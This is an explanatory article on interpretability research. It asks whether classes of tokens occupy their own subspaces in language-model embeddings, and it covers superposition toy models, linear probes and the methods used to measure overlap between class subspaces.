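# Do classes of tokens have their own subspaces in learned embeddings, and do small classes overlap large ones?

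## What it means for a class of tokens to have its own subspace

A language model is a neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in its vocabulary, the model stores a list of numbers called an embedding, which is the same wherever the token occurs. The model's layers turn the embeddings of a passage into further lists of numbers, called activations, which also depend on the surrounding text. For example, "bank" has the same embedding in "river bank" and "savings bank", but different activations.

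Any such list is a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers, usually hundreds or thousands. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the interest in this space to a 2013 finding that the step from the vector for "king" to the vector for "queen" is roughly the step from "man" to "woman". A direction is such a step with its length ignored. It is less clear how widely such regularities hold. GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, scored 75 percent on one test of word-pair analogies and below 30 percent on a larger one.

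The same kind of geometry can be studied for a token class, a set of tokens that share a property, such as nouns, numerals or French words. The vectors of a class may vary along directions that no other class uses, or they may be combinations of directions that many classes use. If classes share directions, small classes might be more likely than large ones to lie within the span of another class's directions.

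### A worked example

Suppose a model has embeddings of only three numbers, and consider two ways it might store three animals and three numerals.

| Token | Arrangement A | Arrangement B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (3, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 0) |
| cat | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| horse | (2, 4, 0) | (2, 4, 0) |
| two | (0, 0, 2) | (2, 0, 1) |
| five | (0, 0, 5) | (5, 0, 1) |
| eight | (0, 0, 8) | (8, 0, 1) |

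The average of the animal vectors is (2, 2, 0). Subtracting it leaves (1, −1, 0) for the dog, (−1, −1, 0) for the cat and (0, 2, 0) for the horse. The third number is always zero, so the animals differ only within a plane. This two-dimensional plane is their class subspace. A class subspace consists of the few directions that account for most of the variation among the vectors of a class.

In arrangement A the numerals differ only in their third number, so their class subspace is a line at right angles to the animal plane. In arrangement B they differ only in their first number, so the line lies inside the plane. The usual measure of overlap is the mean squared cosine of the principal angles, which are the angles between the best-matched directions of the two subspaces. It is 0 in arrangement A and 1 in B.

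Even when the overlap is 1, the share of one class's variation that lies in the other's subspace can depend on which class one starts from. This share is called containment. In arrangement B, all the variation among the numerals lies in the animal plane, but only a quarter of the variation among the animals lies along the numeral line (2 of 8 units of squared distance from the average).

Two classes can be perfectly distinguishable even when their subspaces overlap. In arrangement B, one subspace lies inside the other, but the third coordinate still separates the classes because it is 1 for every numeral and 0 for every animal. The class subspace describes only how members differ from each other, so a value they all share is part of their average instead.

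Real classes don't fit neatly into a subspace, so researchers have to decide how many directions to keep. In *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026) used word vectors of 300 numbers, trained on English Wikipedia. Each word had a separate vector for each part of speech it can have, so "run" the verb and "run" the noun had different vectors. They scaled every vector to the same length, subtracted the average of its part of speech, and applied principal component analysis, which orders directions by how much of the variation each one holds. To compare two parts of speech, they kept the top 100 directions of each. Two unrelated random subspaces of that size already overlap by a third, because each has a third of the space's dimensions. A measured overlap means little unless it is compared with this chance overlap.

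### The atomic and the compositional answer

In the atomic answer, each class, or each combination of properties, has directions that no other class shares. French nouns would have one set, French verbs another, and English nouns a third, unrelated to the French ones. In the compositional answer, there are directions for being French and directions for being a noun, and the embedding of a French noun combines them.

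The two answers differ in how many dimensions they need. Suppose there are ten languages and six parts of speech, and each block of directions has to be 20 dimensions wide. Private blocks for all 60 combinations need 1,200 dimensions, while shared blocks, one for each language and one for each part of speech, need 320. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) draws a related contrast between joint representations, where dimensions multiply, and factored representations, where they add.

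Counting dimensions does not settle whether classes of tokens have their own subspaces. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) applies such a count to the vectors that a model uses to score candidate next tokens. A vocabulary has far more tokens than the model has dimensions, so these vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other, and under certain conditions the best solution makes each one a weighted sum of shared feature directions. One of those conditions is that tokens share semantic attributes, which assumes a good part of the conclusion. More importantly, the argument rules out only a private direction for every *token*. Six parts of speech could still have 50 private dimensions each in a 300-dimensional space. Dimensions run short again only when the classes are combinations of many properties, which can outnumber the dimensions.

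If the compositional answer is right and "French" is the same direction in nouns and in verbs, a classifier that has learned to recognise French from nouns alone should also work on verbs. If nouns and verbs have private directions for French, there is no reason why it should. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, proved a converse for linear classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts. If the classifiers must be correct on all combinations and give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set is used, then under standard training each embedding must be a sum of one part per concept, with the parts for different concepts at right angles. The image models they examined had this structure only partially.

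An atomic representation has right angles between *classes*, while the compositional representation of Uselis and colleagues has them between *properties*. Finding two orthogonal subspaces is therefore not enough to tell which kind of representation a model has learned.

### Thorpe's coloured shapes

In 1989, Thorpe devised examples that illustrate the alternatives, for a debate in neuroscience about how brains encode things. Olah (2023) retells them for artificial networks in *Distributed Representations*. The task is to represent coloured shapes with neurons that are either on or off. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, which make sixteen coloured shapes.

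A *local code* has sixteen neurons, one for each coloured shape. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes this as the most straightforward scheme, with one computing element per entity. It corresponds to the atomic answer. A local code can represent a red circle and a blue square at once without confusion, though it looks wasteful.

A *compositional code* (Thorpe calls it "semi-local") has a neuron for each colour and one for each shape, eight in all, and turns on one of each to represent an object. With two objects, the code can be ambiguous. If the neurons for red, blue, circle and square are all on, they don't show which colour goes with which shape. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) traces this problem to connectionist research in the 1980s. It hardly matters for embeddings, since each one stores a single token, but activations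 may have to represent several things at once.

A *dense code* needs only four neurons, because four on-off neurons have sixteen possible settings. The code assigns each coloured shape its own setting, regardless of its colour or shape. Olah classes this as superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions, and notes that the features are whole coloured shapes, as in the local code.

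The *mixed code* uses separate groups of neurons for colour and shape but encodes the features compactly within each group. Neurons A and B together might represent green, and D and E together might represent square. Three neurons per group would be enough for four colours and four shapes. Mixing the two strategies has limits, because a code with a pattern for every combination of its features has no unused patterns left to store more.

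People often place these codes on a single scale from local to distributed. Olah's point is that composition and superposition are different things, and the overlap between class subspaces shows why the difference matters for a test. Compare the class of red things with the class of blue things, and then with the class of squares:

| Code | Neurons | Overlap, red things and blue things | Overlap, red things and squares | Chance overlap |
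|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 0 | 3/16 | 3/16 |
| Compositional | 8 | 1 | 0 | 3/8 |
| Mixed | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Dense | 4 | 2/3 or more | 2/3 or more | 3/4 |

In the compositional code, red things differ from each other only in shape, and so do blue things, which makes their class subspaces identical. Squares differ from each other only in colour, so their subspace is at right angles to that of the red things, even though the red square belongs to both classes. Overlap between subspaces here depends on which properties vary within each class, not on whether the classes share members. The cleaner comparison is between classes that differ in one property and vary in the same others, like red things and blue things.

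In the dense code, each class spans three of the four dimensions for all but a few assignments of settings. Any two three-dimensional subspaces of a four-dimensional space must share at least a plane, so the overlap is high, but none of it comes from shared parts. A raw overlap of 0.7 in a crowded space therefore may or may not be evidence of composition.

### Why a probe can find a "red" that is not there

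A linear probe is a popular way to look for a feature. The researcher takes vectors with known labels and fits a weight for each coordinate so that the weighted sum predicts the label. High accuracy counts as evidence that the model represents the feature.

Olah applies this to the local code. A probe for red can give weight 1 to the four neurons for red circle, red square and so on, and weight 0 to the other twelve. The weighted sum is 1 for every red shape and 0 for everything else, so the probe is perfect. Yet the code has no red feature, only four unrelated neurons that the researcher's labels group together. The same method gives a perfect probe for "black circles and white triangles", or for any of the 65,536 possible subsets of the sixteen coloured shapes.

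One control is to train a linear probe to accept an arbitrary grouping, such as black circles and white triangles, and reject black triangles and white circles. No linear probe can do this in the compositional code, because the vectors of the two accepted objects have the same sum as the vectors of the two rejected ones. The probe's scores must then have equal sums too, which is impossible if both accepted objects score above the threshold and both rejected ones score below it. Success on arbitrary groupings like this one is therefore a sign of a local code. Another control is to train the probe on three red shapes and test it on the fourth. The probe passes this test in the compositional code. It fails in the local code because the neuron for the missing shape was never on during training, so the probe couldn't learn a useful weight for it.

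The problem also occurs in neural networks. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated data with two hidden variables and found that a network with random, untrained weights allowed almost perfect linear readout of both once it was about 100 neurons wide. The random and trained networks differed in the reverse prediction, from the variables to the network's vectors. In wide networks, the two variables explained about 20 percent of the variation in the vectors when the weights were random and 99 percent when the network was trained with a penalty on large weights.

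The same concern applies to language models. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports successful probes for arithmetic concepts in 1,445 of 1,620 cases across three models. But the subspaces of most pairs of concepts aligned more closely than expected by chance, so the successful probes don't each correspond to a separate structure. Part of the reason for the alignment is that related concepts are functions of the same digits.

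A linear probe's failure is no more reliable a guide than its success. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) analyses two rarely active features that share one dimension, one pushing the value up and the other pushing it down. A linear probe can explain at most half the variation in either feature, however rare they are, but a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers each feature whenever the other is off. Similarly, the dense code's four neurons completely determine the colour, but a linear probe for most colours would fail.

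### Two meanings of "atomic"

Many interpretability papers describe features as atomic. The word usually means that a feature cannot usefully be split into smaller ones, not that a class has directions it shares with no other class. Most of this work uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list.

The newest version of the idea, in Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), explicitly treats atoms as parts. They write a model's vector for a text as z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … , where each a is a fixed direction and each z measures how strongly one feature is present, with most z's at zero. Their example is someone whose window looks out on a tree by a sidewalk, and who coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until a tree appears on its own and has to be called a "nosidewalk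 sidewalktree". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better. Peng and colleagues prove that if vectors are sparse sums of this kind and the inputs are varied enough, any shorter list of directions that still describes every input exactly must use at least twice as many parts for some inputs.

"Sidewalktree" is like the red square in the local code. These atoms correspond to the colours and shapes in Thorpe's example, and a model made of them is *compositional*. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use "atomic" in the same way in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. For three colours and three shapes, they count six atomic features, and they consider it a fault to learn the nine colour-shape combinations instead, which large sparse autoencoders are prone to do. In a real model, they found that a learned direction for "Einstein" could be broken down into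 "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

Levinson (2026) comes closer to blurring the two meanings in *MetaSAEs*, where an atomic feature should represent one concept "drawn from a single underlying representational subspace". This is a requirement on each learned feature, not a claim that a class of tokens has the subspace to itself.

An atom need not be a single direction either. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Their main example of an irreducible feature that needs two dimensions is the days of the week, which they found arranged in a circle. If no other tokens varied in that plane, the two meanings of "atom" would coincide, because the days of the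 week would be both a class with a private subspace and an irreducible feature. Usually the two meanings don't coincide. The nouns could have private directions that split into dozens of irreducible features, and a model could consist entirely of irreducible features without any class having its own directions. Evidence for atoms in the sense of Peng and colleagues therefore doesn't support the atomic answer about classes, and if anything it counts against it.

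### Three meanings of class size

Whether small classes overlap large ones depends on what "small" means. A class can be small because it has few distinct tokens, because its tokens rarely occur in text, or because its meaning is narrow. Xue and colleagues' counts for their Wikipedia corpus show how far the first two measures can diverge.

| Class | Distinct words | Share of vocabulary | Occurrences in text | Share of text |
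|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns and proper nouns | 1,821,083 | 88.5% | 1,077 million | 43.8% |
| Adjectives and adverbs | 130,721 | 6.4% | 270 million | 11.0% |
| All other words | 52,544 | 2.6% | 710 million | 28.9% |
| Verbs | 52,459 | 2.6% | 402 million | 16.3% |

There are well under half as many distinct verbs as adjectives and adverbs combined, but verbs occur about one and a half times as often. Proper nouns make up 72.7 percent of the vocabulary but only around a fifth of the text. In the class of other words, about nine in ten members occur fewer than 100 times, so a few very common words, such as determiners and pronouns, must account for nearly all of the class's occurrences.

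If size means the number of distinct tokens, a class's size limits the dimension of its subspace. The vectors of n tokens can vary in at most n − 1 dimensions, so the seven weekdays have a subspace of at most six dimensions, while a class with thousands of members may spread over most of the space. A class that fills 200 of 300 dimensions will contain about two thirds of the variation of any unrelated class. Small classes would therefore appear to lie inside large ones even if the tokens were placed at random, so only overlap beyond that expected by chance is informative.

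If class size is measured by frequency, a larger class accounts for more of the model's prediction errors. Giving that class its own directions during training can therefore reduce the loss more, and rare classes may have to share directions already in use. Frequency can disagree with the count of distinct tokens. Determiners, for example, occur often but include few distinct tokens, so a finding that "small classes share directions" might hold for them under only one of the two measures.

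Breadth of meaning is a separate case because the narrow class is often part of the broad one. Every difference between two dogs is also a difference between two animals. If a researcher keeps every direction in which animals vary, the dogs' subspace must lie inside the animals' subspace, whatever the model has learned. The comparison is informative only when the researcher keeps just the main directions of animal variation. The difference between a poodle and a beagle may be too small, compared with the difference between a dog and a herring, to show up in those directions.

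## What superposition predicts for large and small classes

One expectation is that frequent classes get their own directions while rare ones share them. Much of the theory behind it comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a small network on artificial data. Their results and later ones only partly support the expectation. Which features share directions also depends on how many dimensions are available and which features occur together.

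### The toy model

The input is a list of numbers, one for each feature. A feature is usually absent, which makes its number zero. When it is present, its number is a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it.

To do this, it learns a direction for each feature in the smaller space. It compresses an input by multiplying each feature's direction by the feature's value and adding up the results. To reconstruct a feature, it takes the dot product of the compressed vector with that feature's direction, adds a constant called the bias, and replaces a negative result with zero (a step known as a ReLU). The reconstruction of an input x is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where the columns of W are the feature directions and b holds the biases. The loss is the sum of the squared errors, each weighted by its feature's importance.

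Without the ReLU, storing more features than the network has dimensions never lowers its loss. The network represents the most important features at right angles to one another and leaves out the rest. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on how often features are active. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and five dimensions. These stored only five features when every feature was always active, and more when features were active less often. The less important features were the first to share dimensions. At first they shared in *antipodal pairs*, with two features pointing in opposite directions along one line. The ReLU then prevents errors except when both features are active at once.

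Elhage and colleagues measure how much room a feature gets by its "dimensionality". They project every feature's vector, including this feature's own, onto this feature's direction, then divide this feature's squared length by the sum of the squared projections. The result is 1 for a feature with a dimension to itself, 1/2 for a member of an antipodal pair, and 2/5 for each of five features that form a regular pentagon in a plane.

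The pentagon's shape depends on how often each feature is active. It appeared when each of the five features was active 5 percent of the time. When one feature became more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When it became rarer, they moved toward it, until the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs and the network stopped representing the rare feature.

### Two features, one hidden unit

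The smallest case can be worked out by hand. Suppose two features are active independently, with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the network has one hidden unit, so it can store a single number.

The model can place the two features at opposite ends of one direction and store the first value minus the second. When both are active, it reconstructs the larger value as the difference between them and the smaller value as zero. Both reconstructions are off by the smaller value, so the total squared error is twice the square of that value. This averages 1/3 for two random values between 0 and 1. Both features are active with probability p₁p₂, so the expected squared error is p₁p₂/3.

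Alternatively, it can give the unit to one feature and always predict the average of the other. The loss is then the other feature's variance, which is p₂/3 − p₂²/4 for the second feature. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, derive both losses in a more general form.

| Arrangement | Cost | With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite ends of one direction | p₁p₂/3 | 0.0167 |
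| Unit for the first, average for the second | p₂/3 − p₂²/4 | 0.0308 |
| Unit for the second, average for the first | p₁/3 − p₁²/4 | 0.1042 |

Sharing gives little more than half the loss of dropping the rare feature. Its loss stays lower as long as p₁ is below 1 − 3p₂/4, which is 0.925 here. Making the second feature even rarer hardly changes the comparison, because both losses fall almost in proportion. How often the common feature is active matters more.

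The result also depends on the two features occurring independently. If the rare feature occurs only with the common one, both are active 10 percent of the time and sharing gives a loss of 0.0333, which is worse than dropping the rare feature. If they never occur together, sharing adds no loss. The table also doesn't cover every possible arrangement. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* mentions an exact calculation by Tom McGrath, for the version without biases, that adds a "confused feature" regime.

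In the shared arrangement, the rare feature lies entirely within the common feature's direction, so their overlap is 1. They share a line only because they rarely occur together, not because the rare feature is made of the common one, and the two may be unrelated. This kind of overlap is therefore not evidence for the compositional answer.

It would also be wrong to conclude that rare features generally share with common ones. The same formula gives different answers when there are more features:

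| How often the features are active | Dimensions | Pairing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 2 | Common feature alone, rare ones together | 0.0033 |
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 2 | One rare feature alone, the other with the common one | 0.0167 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 2 | Each common feature with a rare one | 0.0333 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 2 | Common features together, rare ones together | 0.0867 |

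With three features, there is room to keep the common one separate, and it is better for the rare ones to share space with each other. With four, every feature has to share, and the worst choice is to put the two common features together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) covers only the first case, explaining that rare features can share a neighbourhood with other rare features because they are seldom active at the same time.

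A token class also involves more than one feature, and its members may differ in features that are common elsewhere. For example, the nouns in a rare class can be singular or plural, a distinction that is frequent across the language. Only features confined to the class have to be at least as rare as the class.

Guo and colleagues studied networks with 10,000 equally important features. In one set of networks, all features were equally frequent and an average of 50 were active at once. Narrow networks stored some of these identical features and dropped the rest, while networks above a critical width stored all of them. This width grows roughly as E·log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E the average number active. When frequencies were unequal, networks stored the frequent features first, and those features took up more dimensions and had less interference. The analysis covers only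 moderate inequality. In its detailed example, frequency falls as 1/rank^0.2, compared with about 1/rank for tokens in text.

### Composition uses up the room

Features can share a direction with little interference only if they are seldom active together. Olah argues more generally that composition and superposition compete for the same capacity. Ten on-off neurons have 1,024 possible settings, and ten on-off features that combine freely use all of them, leaving none for an eleventh feature. If only one feature is active at a time, the same neurons can distinguish 1,024 features, though reading them out takes a nonlinear step.

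Most real cases lie in between. If at most two features are active at once, there are enough settings for 44 features, which have 991 such combinations, including the one with no active features. The combinations that never occur leave what Olah calls "holes", which superposition uses to store more features.

For tokens, the argument implies that different values of one property can share directions more easily than different properties can. A token is rarely both French and Finnish, so the directions for those languages can overlap with little interference. Language and part of speech combine freely, so overlap between their directions would cause more interference. Embeddings arranged this way would resemble Thorpe's mixed code. The number of dimensions a class needs would then depend on how many independent ways its members vary, as well as on its frequency. A rare class that varies in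 ten independent properties could need more dimensions than a frequent class that varies in two.

### Why groups of features settle into orthogonal subspaces

Toy networks sometimes produce what looks like the atomic answer. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" are the two ends of a line at right angles to that plane. Features interfere within each group but not between groups. Elhage and colleagues found this combination of triangle and pair in their trained networks. Geometers call a shape built from parts in orthogonal subspaces a tegum product.

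*Toy Models and Tegum Products* (Jermyn, 2022) explains this division of the space as a trade-off between the number of overlaps and the size of the largest ones. Dividing the space into k orthogonal subspaces removes all interference between vectors in different subspaces. But vectors within a subspace are more crowded than they would be if all the vectors were spread over all the dimensions, which gives more freedom to keep them apart.

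Whether many small subspaces or a single space is better depends on how steeply the loss rises with overlap. If small overlaps raise the loss nearly as much as large ones, many small subspaces are best because they produce fewer overlaps. If large overlaps raise the loss disproportionately, a single space is best. For 100,000 features in 10,000 dimensions, Jermyn found numerically that a single space becomes better when the loss grows slightly faster than the square of the overlap. Fewer, larger subspaces are more likely to be best when features are rarely active, because a negative bias removes the effect of small overlaps and only large ones still raise the loss.

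In the comments, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda objected that vectors can be orthogonal without forming separate groups. For example, eight vectors spaced 45 degrees apart in a plane include 8 orthogonal pairs, but can't be divided into two orthogonal groups. Jermyn had thought that zero interference required separate subspaces, and conceded the point. The reply was that separate subspaces give more orthogonal pairs. Placing four of the eight vectors on each of two perpendicular lines gives 16. With 1,000 vectors in 100 dimensions, two separate subspaces give 250,000 orthogonal pairs, while ten overlapping sets of 100 orthogonal vectors give about 50,000. This shows that separate subspaces beat one particular alternative, but not that they are the best arrangement. As Nanda pointed out, it also doesn't explain why the subspaces have two or three dimensions, since single lines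 would give more orthogonal pairs.

Ivanov and colleagues have since proved a stronger result, that every feature lies in one of a set of mutually orthogonal subspaces if the dimensionalities of all the features add up to the number of dimensions. In 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features, the sums came close to this limit. But some features spread over several subspaces when activity was very sparse, which is the condition closest to language. The theorem also allows a single subspace that fills the whole space, so it doesn't guarantee separate groups.

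Even where separate groups form, they may not match classes that a linguist would recognise. If all features are independent and equally frequent, nothing in the data determines which ones end up together. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tests this by comparing the angles between the same labelled vectors across ten training runs per condition. The correlation between runs was 0.17 to 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated, and 0.80 to 0.92 when correlations linked all the inputs. An orthogonal group is therefore more likely to correspond to a token class if the class is reflected in which features occur together.

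### Features that occur together

Elhage and colleagues found that a network places correlated features at right angles if it has room. With less room, it places them side by side, so that one slightly activates the other instead of suppressing it. With still less, it merges them into one direction that represents their sum. Features that don't occur together tend to share directions, as opposites where possible. In a larger network with two sets of correlated features, the features within each set were nearly orthogonal to one another, although the network as a whole used superposition. Two classes could therefore overlap heavily because they are unrelated and rarely appear in the same context.

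The opposite can happen with real text. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Related words formed clusters when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training penalised large weights.

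Overlap between correlated words can help. If "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, part of the evidence for "Christmas" can come from the direction of "December". Filtering out interference requires a vector of about unit length for every word, so the total squared length is about the number of words. Exploiting correlations requires a total squared length of only about the number of dimensions, which is an advantage when training penalizes large weights or when there are few dimensions relative to the number of words.

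Rare words can also share directions with other words because the words are related, as they do in Prieto and colleagues' network. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band members were too infrequent to get nearly independent dimensions. The network could hardly reconstruct them when they were the only word in the input, but did much better in real passages. In 81 percent of the passages containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved its reconstruction. A purely linear decoder could read out the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear one. As the network grew wider, the months of the year became nearly orthogonal while the Roman numerals were still overlapping, so a class may have its own directions in one model but not in a narrower one.

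### Tokens never share a position

All these networks compress inputs in which several features are active together. An embedding layer instead receives exactly one token at each position in a text, so it returns one stored vector and never a sum of two. In the two-feature calculation, the probability of both features being active would be zero, and placing two tokens at opposite ends of a line would not add to the loss.

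Embeddings interfere when two tokens have similar vectors, because later layers that respond to one will also respond to the other. Avoiding this can take surprisingly few dimensions. In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, Roe and Goldstein trained a network with 100 features, two dimensions and no ReLU, and counted only the error on one target feature per input. In one such network, 31 of the 100 features produced the highest output for themselves when presented alone. With sparser inputs, more than 50 did. Commenters objected that the task becomes unrealistically easy if false activations of other features carry no penalty. Language model training does impose such a penalty, because raising the score of a wrong next token lowers the probability of the right one.

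Unlike mutually exclusive classes, a token's properties can occur together. An embedding for a French plural noun has to carry "French", "plural" and "noun", so these features interfere as they do in the toy model. Superposition is therefore a reason to expect embeddings to keep different properties apart, but only a weak reason to expect them to keep the subspaces of mutually exclusive classes apart. The toy model becomes more relevant in later layers, where an activation can combine information from several tokens.

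### How orthogonal real embeddings are

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) compares two regimes, switching between them by changing the penalty on large weights. In *weak superposition*, the network stores only the most frequent features, about as many as it has dimensions. In *strong superposition*, it stores all the features, and they overlap.

Under strong superposition, the average squared cosine between two feature vectors falls roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. Frequent features tended to have longer vectors, and to overlap much less with others when frequencies were very unequal. To explain the losses in that case, Liu and colleagues imagined an extreme arrangement in which rare features are packed into a small angle, so they overlap heavily with each other but little with the frequent ones. They consider this picture oversimplified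 and think the space a feature gets may shrink gradually as its frequency falls.

If language models behaved similarly, rare classes would overlap mainly with other rare classes, contrary to the idea that small classes lie within large ones. This pattern would not be conclusive either, because rare tokens can also have similar vectors when training has barely moved them.

Liu and colleagues examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as one feature and used the vectors that score possible next tokens. No token had a vector of zero length, which they take as a sign of strong superposition. The average squared cosine between vectors again fell roughly as 1/m, though with much scatter. But two random directions in m dimensions also have an average squared cosine of 1/m. Since most pairs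 of tokens come from unrelated classes, the average over all pairs can be close to chance even if the members of one class overlap strongly.

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, examined input embeddings in dozens of open models. For each model, Guha set the threshold for tolerable overlap between unrelated tokens at the average cosine between tokens plus two standard deviations. The models fell into two groups. In one, the threshold was below 0.1, so most tokens were nearly orthogonal. In the other, it was above 0.2, and the average cosine was typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Nearly all models in the second group use the same matrix for input embeddings and for scoring next tokens.

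The number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit into a space depends on how much overlap is permitted. With an overlap threshold of 0.0645, a standard formula for random vectors gives 277 directions for Llama 2 7B's 4,096 dimensions, far fewer than the model's 32,000 tokens. Guha therefore fitted a new formula to vectors optimised to lie as far apart as possible, which gave about 40 million directions.

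Neither number is a reliable limit for the model. Both formulas require *every* pair of directions to stay below the threshold, but the threshold is the average plus two standard deviations, which a few percent of token pairs normally exceed. By Guha's measure, 32,000 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would have a threshold of about 0.03. Llama's embeddings are less orthogonal than that, so the number of embeddings is not evidence of unusually efficient packing. The estimate also depends heavily on the formula, and a simpler version that Guha fitted to the same data gives about 2 billion.

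An embedding space can have room for millions of nearly orthogonal directions, but only 81 fully orthogonal subspaces of 50 dimensions fit into 4,096 dimensions. Small overlaps between single vectors also add up when a class has many members. For example, a few thousand noun vectors can together span the whole space, including every verb, even if they are nearly orthogonal to one another and to each verb.

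## How to measure the overlap between two class subspaces

Comparing the main directions of two classes takes eight steps: choose the tokens, choose embeddings or activations, normalise the vectors, centre them, decide whether to weight them by frequency, run principal component analysis, choose how many directions to keep, and compute the principal angles. Each choice can change the result.

### Choosing tokens and vectors

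A word on both lists, like "run" among nouns and verbs, raises the overlap because its vector helps determine both subspaces. Xue and colleagues avoided this by using separate vectors for each part of speech. With an existing language model, a researcher can drop the ambiguous words or use activations, which may differ between the noun and the verb.

A word's activations also vary with its context. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined activations from six language models for words that occur in two grammatical classes, and found that 56 to 72 percent of the variation came from the particular context a word appeared in. A subspace fitted to single occurrences would therefore mostly describe contexts. Averaging each word's activations over many contexts reduces this problem.

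### Normalising

Principal component analysis works with squared distances, so a few long vectors can determine the main directions. Scaling every vector to length 1 prevents this, though how much scaling matters depends on the embeddings. Quigley (2026), in *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, ranked pairs of words by the distance between their vectors and then by the angle. The two rankings largely agreed for a set of GloVe vectors (correlation 0.77) but were almost unrelated for a set of Word2Vec vectors (0.09).

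In activations, a single coordinate can also be far larger than the rest. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that one coordinate held 59 percent of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and one held 32 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. The largest in OLMo-3 held 1.4 percent. Such a coordinate will make unrelated classes seem to overlap. Among random directions drawn to match each model's activations, 5 percent of pairs had a cosine above 0.995 in Qwen and above 0.26 in OLMo-3.

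The usual remedy is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, as Houghton and colleagues do. But this changes angles as well as lengths, so it can create or remove overlap. For example, the direction (1, 0, 1) is 45 degrees from the first axis, but if rescaling stretches the third coordinate tenfold, it becomes (1, 0, 10), which is 84 degrees from that axis. Measuring the overlap with and without rescaling is therefore worthwhile. In OLMo-3, which has no dominant coordinate, Reblitz-Richardson reached the same conclusion both ways.

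### Centring

Centring a class on its own average removes whatever all its members share, including any shared difference from another class. If the Finnish word vectors were the French word vectors shifted by one fixed vector, the centred subspaces of the two languages would be identical.

Centring the embeddings on the global average keeps the difference between the class averages but makes it look like overlap. With only two classes, the global average lies on the line between the class averages, so both classes are off-centre along that line, in opposite directions. Variance doesn't depend on sign, so the direction that separates the classes is counted as one they share.

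Leaving the vectors uncentred has a similar effect, because embeddings often share a large average. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compares the arrangement of token vectors in different models. Subtracting the vocabulary average raised agreement between model families from 0.498 to 0.885. Before the subtraction, one model's arrangement correlated negatively with all the others.

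It is safest to centre each class on its own average and report the distance between the averages separately. Sometimes the averages themselves are of interest. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes two ways to build a subspace for language from translations of the same problems. One uses only the average activation of each of eleven languages, so it has at most ten dimensions and captures stable offsets between languages. The other subtracts each problem's average activation from those of its translations and identifies directions that recur across problems. The two subspaces reflect different ideas of what a language contributes, so their overlaps with a third subspace may differ.

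### Weighting by frequency

An unweighted analysis describes the vocabulary, because every word counts once. A weighted analysis describes the text. Xue and colleagues used weights, with the class average

μ = Σ nᵢuᵢ / Σ nᵢ

where uᵢ is a word's vector scaled to length 1 and nᵢ is how often the word occurs. They weighted the covariance in the same way.

Using weights changes which directions are kept. Xue and colleagues kept 100 directions for each part of speech and tested whether verbs could still be matched to nouns derived from them, such as "decide" to "decision". The score was 0.395 without weights and 0.245 with them, where 1 is perfect.

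Weighting words by frequency also reduces the effective sample size, a common measure of which is (Σnᵢ)² / Σnᵢ², where nᵢ is the frequency of word i. For a class of 10,000 words whose frequency falls as 1/rank, this is about 58, so leaving out a handful of common words may noticeably change the weighted subspace.

### Choosing the number of directions

The principal directions of a class are the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix, and the researcher keeps the first k. Using the same k for every class makes the overlap expected by chance the same for all pairs, though it may cut off real variation in one class and add noise to another. Alternatively, the researcher can keep enough directions to cover a fixed share of the variance, say 90 percent. This suits each class better but gives more varied classes larger subspaces, which raises the overlap expected by chance.

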